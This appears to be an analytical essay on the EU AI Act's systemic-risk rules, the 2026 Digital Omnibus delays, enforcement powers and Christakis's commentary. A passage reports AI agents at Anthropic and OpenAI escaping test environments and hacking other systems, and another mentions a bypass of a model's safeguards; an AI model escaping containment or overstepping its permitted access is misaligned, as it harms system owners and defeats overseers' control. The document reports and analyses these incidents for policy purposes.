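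Carey argues that the Act's split between models and the systems built on them is a more serious problem. The Act recognises systemic risk in the model, but people mostly use the model through a product, which faces strict rules only if it falls into a high-risk category. A general chatbot with millions of users could spread false claims before an election and still not count as high-risk. The model's developer would still have to assess that risk, but may know little about how another company has set up the chatbot.

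### A definition that goes in circles

The chair's other fellows have examined what "systemic risk" means more closely than the pyramid paper does. Kutterer agrees with Christakis and Karathanasis on the main point, finding that the new rules expand the risk categories without departing substantially from the risk-based approach. She also thinks the rules target a few companies and benefit everyone who builds on those companies' models.

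She objects to the definitions, which she calls tautological. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches the most advanced models. A developer can't tell from these definitions which harms to look for. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 listed risks such as bias, disinformation and privacy violations, but most of them had already appeared in smaller models. A strict reading of the definition would exclude them, even though the recital names several of them as examples.

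The set of models that count as "most advanced" also changes over time, while the 10^25 threshold stays the same. GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023 and no longer is, but the presumption still covers it. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the model no longer meets the definition.

A year after he and Christakis published the pyramid, Karathanasis (2025) took up the problem in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*. He finds the definition of systemic risk ambiguous, partly because it uses both "high-impact" and "significant impact". He thinks it allows two readings, which raise different problems about where a risk must come from and how far it must affect the EU market. He then tests the categories of risk in the code of practice for general-purpose AI, such as cyber offences and loss of control, against five factors, including their effects on markets and society and how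 far they can spread. He worries that providers will exploit the ambiguity, for example by admitting that a risk is significant but denying that it is systemic.

The worry is reasonable, but vague wording alone won't get a large model out of the systemic-risk class. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to belong there, and its provider has to persuade the Commission otherwise. The ambiguity matters more once a model is in the class, when its provider decides which risks to assess. The chair published both fellows' work with a notice that it doesn't necessarily reflect other members' views, so neither critique can be attributed to Christakis.

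### Was it the right approach to save?

In *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, argues that the Act's rules for powerful models are not risk-based. He says a risk-based law should regulate applications rather than technology. Since a general-purpose model has no particular application, he thinks it is nearly impossible to set precise standards for its risks. CCIA Europe, a tech industry association, supported his research, though he describes the work as independent.

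Christakis is right that regulators can't quantify most systemic risks. But his argument goes too far if it means they can't assess a model before they know how it will be used. A developer can test whether a model finds security flaws in software without knowing who its customers will be.

Ebers also says the threshold was political, because France and Germany successfully lobbied to keep two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it. If that was the aim, it didn't work for long. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large, released less than three months after the December deal, took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, just over the limit. France doesn't seem to have been satisfied with the deal, since Christakis and Karathanasis cite a report from a week later that it still wanted looser rules. Ebers thinks the problem can be fixed, because the Commission can replace the threshold or supplement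 it with better measures.

In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, a UCLA Law Review article, Leufer and Hidvegi (2024) object to the risk-based approach itself. They argue that the EU weakened human rights protection when it moved away from the GDPR's rights-based model. Under the GDPR, people can ask a company for the data it holds on them even if the processing is low-risk. Under the AI Act, a company's obligations to them depend mostly on its system's risk class. Ebers takes a similar view on this point, despite his industry funding. He argues that an action either violates a fundamental right or doesn't, and that such violations don't fit easily on a scale from minor to serious.

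This objection applies to the 2021 draft as much as to the final law, so general-purpose AI didn't create the problem. The GDPR still applies alongside the Act and preserves some of the rights that Leufer and Hidvegi want to protect, but it gives much less help to someone harmed by a model that never processed their data, such as a patient whose hospital loses power in an AI-assisted cyberattack.

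## How has the Act been applied, and what has Christakis said since?

In their new pyramid, Christakis and Karathanasis put systemic-risk models below high-risk systems because the duties on the models' developers were lighter. But those duties began in August 2025, and the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest. For now, the Act requires more of a company that develops a systemic-risk model than of one that sells high-risk software, such as a tool for ranking job applicants.

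### The timetable, old and new

In March 2024 Christakis and Karathanasis expected most of the Act to become enforceable after two years, and they told companies to start preparing. The law as first adopted matched that expectation. Prighter's copy of the Act's final provisions, *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, gives 2 August 2026 as the general start date, with some rules starting earlier and the rules for AI in regulated products starting a year later.

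The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed several of these dates. The new high-risk dates below come from the EU's official text of the Omnibus and match those in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Council of the EU's statement on its final vote.

| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| First set of bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
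| Fines for providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| Bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Deadline for national test schemes ("sandboxes") | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

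The Omnibus did not change the earlier bans or the duties on models, as the law firm Steptoe stresses in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those models, took on its full enforcement role in August 2026 as planned, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026).

Some of the changes are permanent. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Machinery is no longer subject to the main high-risk regime. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

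### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. The Omnibus gives two main reasons for it. The technical standards that show companies how to meet the high-risk requirements were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce those requirements. Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council told Euronews that many governments had missed the August 2025 deadline to name these authorities (*European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025). Without the authorities, the outside bodies that check some high-risk systems could not get official approval. Taidi's organisation represents those bodies, so it has a commercial interest, but the recitals to the Omnibus acknowledge the same problem.

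The main objection is that the EU weakened protections before anyone had tried them. In *AI Omnibus deal* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, urged legislators to reject the deal and called instead for guidance, resources and strong enforcement. EDRi later added in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that the change emboldens industry lobbying and undermines the EU's credibility.

EDRi is right that the delay burdens job applicants and borrowers, who have to wait longer for protection because public bodies and standards organisations missed their deadlines. But keeping the August 2026 date would not have produced the missing standards. Companies would have had to guess what "accurate" or "robust" required, and in some countries no authority would have been ready to correct them. A delay was reasonable, but the Omnibus does little to prevent another one. It requires the Commission to have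 guidance and other support ready "in due time" but sets no penalty for failing to do so.

The delay can also exempt some systems for longer than sixteen months, because there is a grace period for systems already on the market. For example, if a company sells its first copy of a nurse-ranking tool to a private clinic in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to other private clinics after the rules start, with no high-risk duties, until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

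The grace period was in the original Act, but the new dates give companies longer to use it. The grace period also gives them a reason not to change old designs, which is an odd incentive for a safety law. Many companies will lose the exemption anyway, because AI products tend to change often.

The Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* (2026). Only 49 members had abstained on the Act itself. The European affairs committee of the French Senate (2026) objected to the speed of the negotiations and the lack of an impact assessment, and warned that the digital industry could end up dictating the rules. By contrast, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues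 that the high-risk rules are still too demanding.

Christakis does not appear to have commented publicly on the Omnibus.

### How much testing is enough?

In their 2024 paper, Christakis and Karathanasis raised some practical questions about powerful models that the Omnibus and the first enforcement efforts have begun to answer. One was how the AI Office would judge adversarial testing. They expected the Office to have significant discretion in deciding whether a company had tested enough.

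The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, narrows that discretion a little. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their most capable models, with some exceptions, and the AI Office can check whether they have done so.

But the code is voluntary and has "limited legal effect", according to the recitals to the Omnibus. A company that follows it is not legally presumed to have complied with the Act. A developer could run every test in the code and still face an argument that it should have done more. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal legal act. The paper's prediction therefore looks right. Wide discretion does have some advantages here, because a fixed list of tests would soon go out of date.

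The discretion matters more now that the Commission can act on its judgement. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The EU insists that such threats make the law strong enough, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026).

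It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough staff to use these powers. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes growing doubts about regulators' resources. Under the Omnibus, the Commission should give the Office enough money and permanent experts, but this appears only in a recital, and the Omnibus sets no number.

### When the test itself causes harm

Christakis and Karathanasis asked whether companies would test their models thoroughly enough. The incidents of 2026 raised the separate question of whether companies could keep the tests contained.

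Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Euronews called this the Act's first enforcement test in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported, and Reuters relayed, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month into whether either company had broken the law.

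The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026).

However, providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its use. According to the recital that Christakis and Karathanasis quote from the draft, systemic risks can arise along a model's "entire lifecycle". These passages would make little sense if nothing that happened in a laboratory could count.

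Whether the exemption for work before release applies may depend largely on which model escaped. The exemption is hard to apply to a model already on sale, but the defence is much stronger if the company had never released the model. That could leave the EU with the least power over the models that developers themselves consider too dangerous to sell.

Even a successful investigation would not compensate the owner of a hacked system. In Jahangir's programme, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left when the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and the case for a new European approach.

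### Incidents in other companies' products

Christakis and Karathanasis also asked how much a model's provider should have to report about products that other companies run. Suppose the nurse-ranking tool built on Meta's Llama model runs on the software company's own servers, and for a month it rejects every applicant over fifty. Meta has no logs from those servers, so it may never know there is a problem to report.

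The code of practice partly addresses this. Signatories must tell the public and the companies that build on their models how to report incidents back to them, and must pass on what they know to the AI Office. The software company therefore has somewhere to send a report, but isn't obliged to send one. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it hasn't made this commitment, although the Act's own reporting duty still applies to it.

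The tool's maker would have a separate duty to report to a national authority once the high-risk rules apply, which the Omnibus has delayed until December 2027. Until then, the maker has the weakest duty in the chain to disclose the incident, even though it knows the most about it.

The Omnibus helps more where one company makes both the model and the product. The AI Office now generally supervises both, even if two firms in the same corporate group developed them. It can order access to the product, inspect business premises in the EU and make the company keep its records. National authorities stay in charge of some uses, including those in law enforcement, border management and financial institutions. For an ordinary chatbot from a company that trains its own models, one regulator can therefore examine both the model and the product. The authors' question remains open mainly for products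 like the nurse-ranking tool.

### Have the rules held back European models?

The French government and others worried that the duties on powerful models would stop Europe from developing its own. Christakis and Karathanasis reported this worry without endorsing it and wrote that much would depend on how the Commission assessed the duties.

There is little evidence either way so far. The duties apply to every provider that puts a model on the EU market, so American rivals must meet them there too. Compliance still costs smaller companies more in proportion to their income, since they need many of the same tests and documents. The French company Mistral signed the code of practice in 2025, which suggests that it found the commitments acceptable. But refusing might have invited closer scrutiny, so its signature doesn't show that the commitments cost little to meet.

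The Omnibus eased this burden only slightly. It gave small and medium-sized companies simpler quality management procedures for high-risk systems and extended some of the Act's help for small firms to slightly larger ones. It left the duties on models unchanged. European developers also have less money and computing power than the largest American companies, so the Act's effect is hard to isolate.

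### Health chatbots that Europeans can't use

Christakis has looked more closely at how European law affects American products. *The Health AI Agent Rush* (Christakis, 2026) compares health services that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Perplexity launched between January and March 2026. Most of them connect a chatbot to a user's medical records and fitness apps. All five companies keep health data separate from ordinary chats and promise some limits on using it for training. None offers its full service in Europe.

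He concludes that excluding Europeans "serves neither innovation nor protection". He names three laws that stand in the way:

- **The GDPR:** Article 9 generally prohibits processing health data unless a condition such as explicit consent applies.
- **The Medical Device Regulation:** This could cover a chatbot whose intended purpose includes diagnosing or monitoring illness, whatever its disclaimers.
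- **The AI Act:** Some health systems may count as high-risk, which would add duties such as human oversight and a conformity assessment.

But Christakis puts much of the blame on the companies. People already tell ordinary chatbots about their symptoms, he argues, so a company could offer Europeans stronger privacy for those conversations without creating any new legal obstacle. The legal difficulties begin when it imports medical records. Because the companies offered stronger privacy and record-sharing as one package, Europeans got neither.

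The argument is persuasive on privacy, but the AI Act probably explains little of the exclusion. Its high-risk rules did not apply in early 2026 and still don't. Annex III does not list health advice, so a general health chatbot would most likely qualify as high-risk by being a medical device that needs an outside assessment. In that case, the Medical Device Regulation would already be an obstacle. OpenAI also excluded the United Kingdom and Switzerland, where the AI Act is not the local law.

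Law also cannot be the whole explanation. Christakis acknowledges that OpenAI gave no public reason for excluding Europe. Its medical-records partner served only the United States, and the other four companies launched only there. OpenAI's service is the best evidence for his view because it was open to other countries but explicitly closed to Europe.

Christakis suggests letting such products operate in Europe in the Act's regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI under official supervision. The Omnibus hinders this idea by giving governments another year to set up their sandboxes, but helps it by letting the AI Office create one for the whole EU, open to products that companies build on their own models. ChatGPT Health would seem to fit, though small companies get priority. Data protection authorities would take part where a product uses personal data, which matters because the GDPR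 is one of the main obstacles.

### The limits of enforcement abroad

It is easier to keep a product out of Europe when its maker wants to obey European law. In February 2026, Christakis wrote an IAPP article on the "China data question". It examines how Chinese AI services collect data directly, what happens when others deploy Chinese open-source models, and how far EU law can reach abroad.

In 2025 Berlin's data protection authority asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, from their app stores over alleged illegal transfers of personal data to China. It used a Digital Services Act procedure designed for illegal content. Regulators can put pressure on app stores because the stores have business to protect in Europe, but removing an app doesn't delete a model that people have already downloaded. If a European company runs that model on its own servers, the data need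 not go to China. The Commission could face the same practical limit under the AI Act if it ordered a foreign developer to withdraw an open model.

### The American order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for everyone. Politicians across Europe said the order proved that Washington could switch off the continent's technology.

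Christakis disagrees. According to press reports, officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, because someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. He argues that the government then used export controls because no other law let it stop the models as quickly. Those controls depend on whether a user is foreign, so he thinks the order's wording came from the law it used rather than from a plan to target Europe. His evidence is good but relies partly on anonymous accounts of what officials wanted, and he limits his conclusion to the public record.

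He also finds the European anger ironic, because a government had restricted a powerful model whose safeguards people could allegedly bypass, which is "the same safety logic Europe itself has championed". But he criticises the government's secrecy, its reported ninety-minute ultimatum and its failure to consult or warn allies. He also argues that sorting users by nationality was a poor security measure, since it shut out a French hospital's cyber-defenders but was not aimed at an American criminal.

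He wasn't writing about the AI Act, but his criticisms help in judging the powers that the Commission gained seven weeks later. For a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model, the AI Office must give the company its preliminary findings before formally declaring a breach, and must publish the decision. Those steps would answer some of his complaints about secrecy, but they would also take time, which is a problem if a newly discovered flaw is dangerous. The Office has more general powers to order a product off the market, but it has not yet had to show how quickly or openly it would use them.
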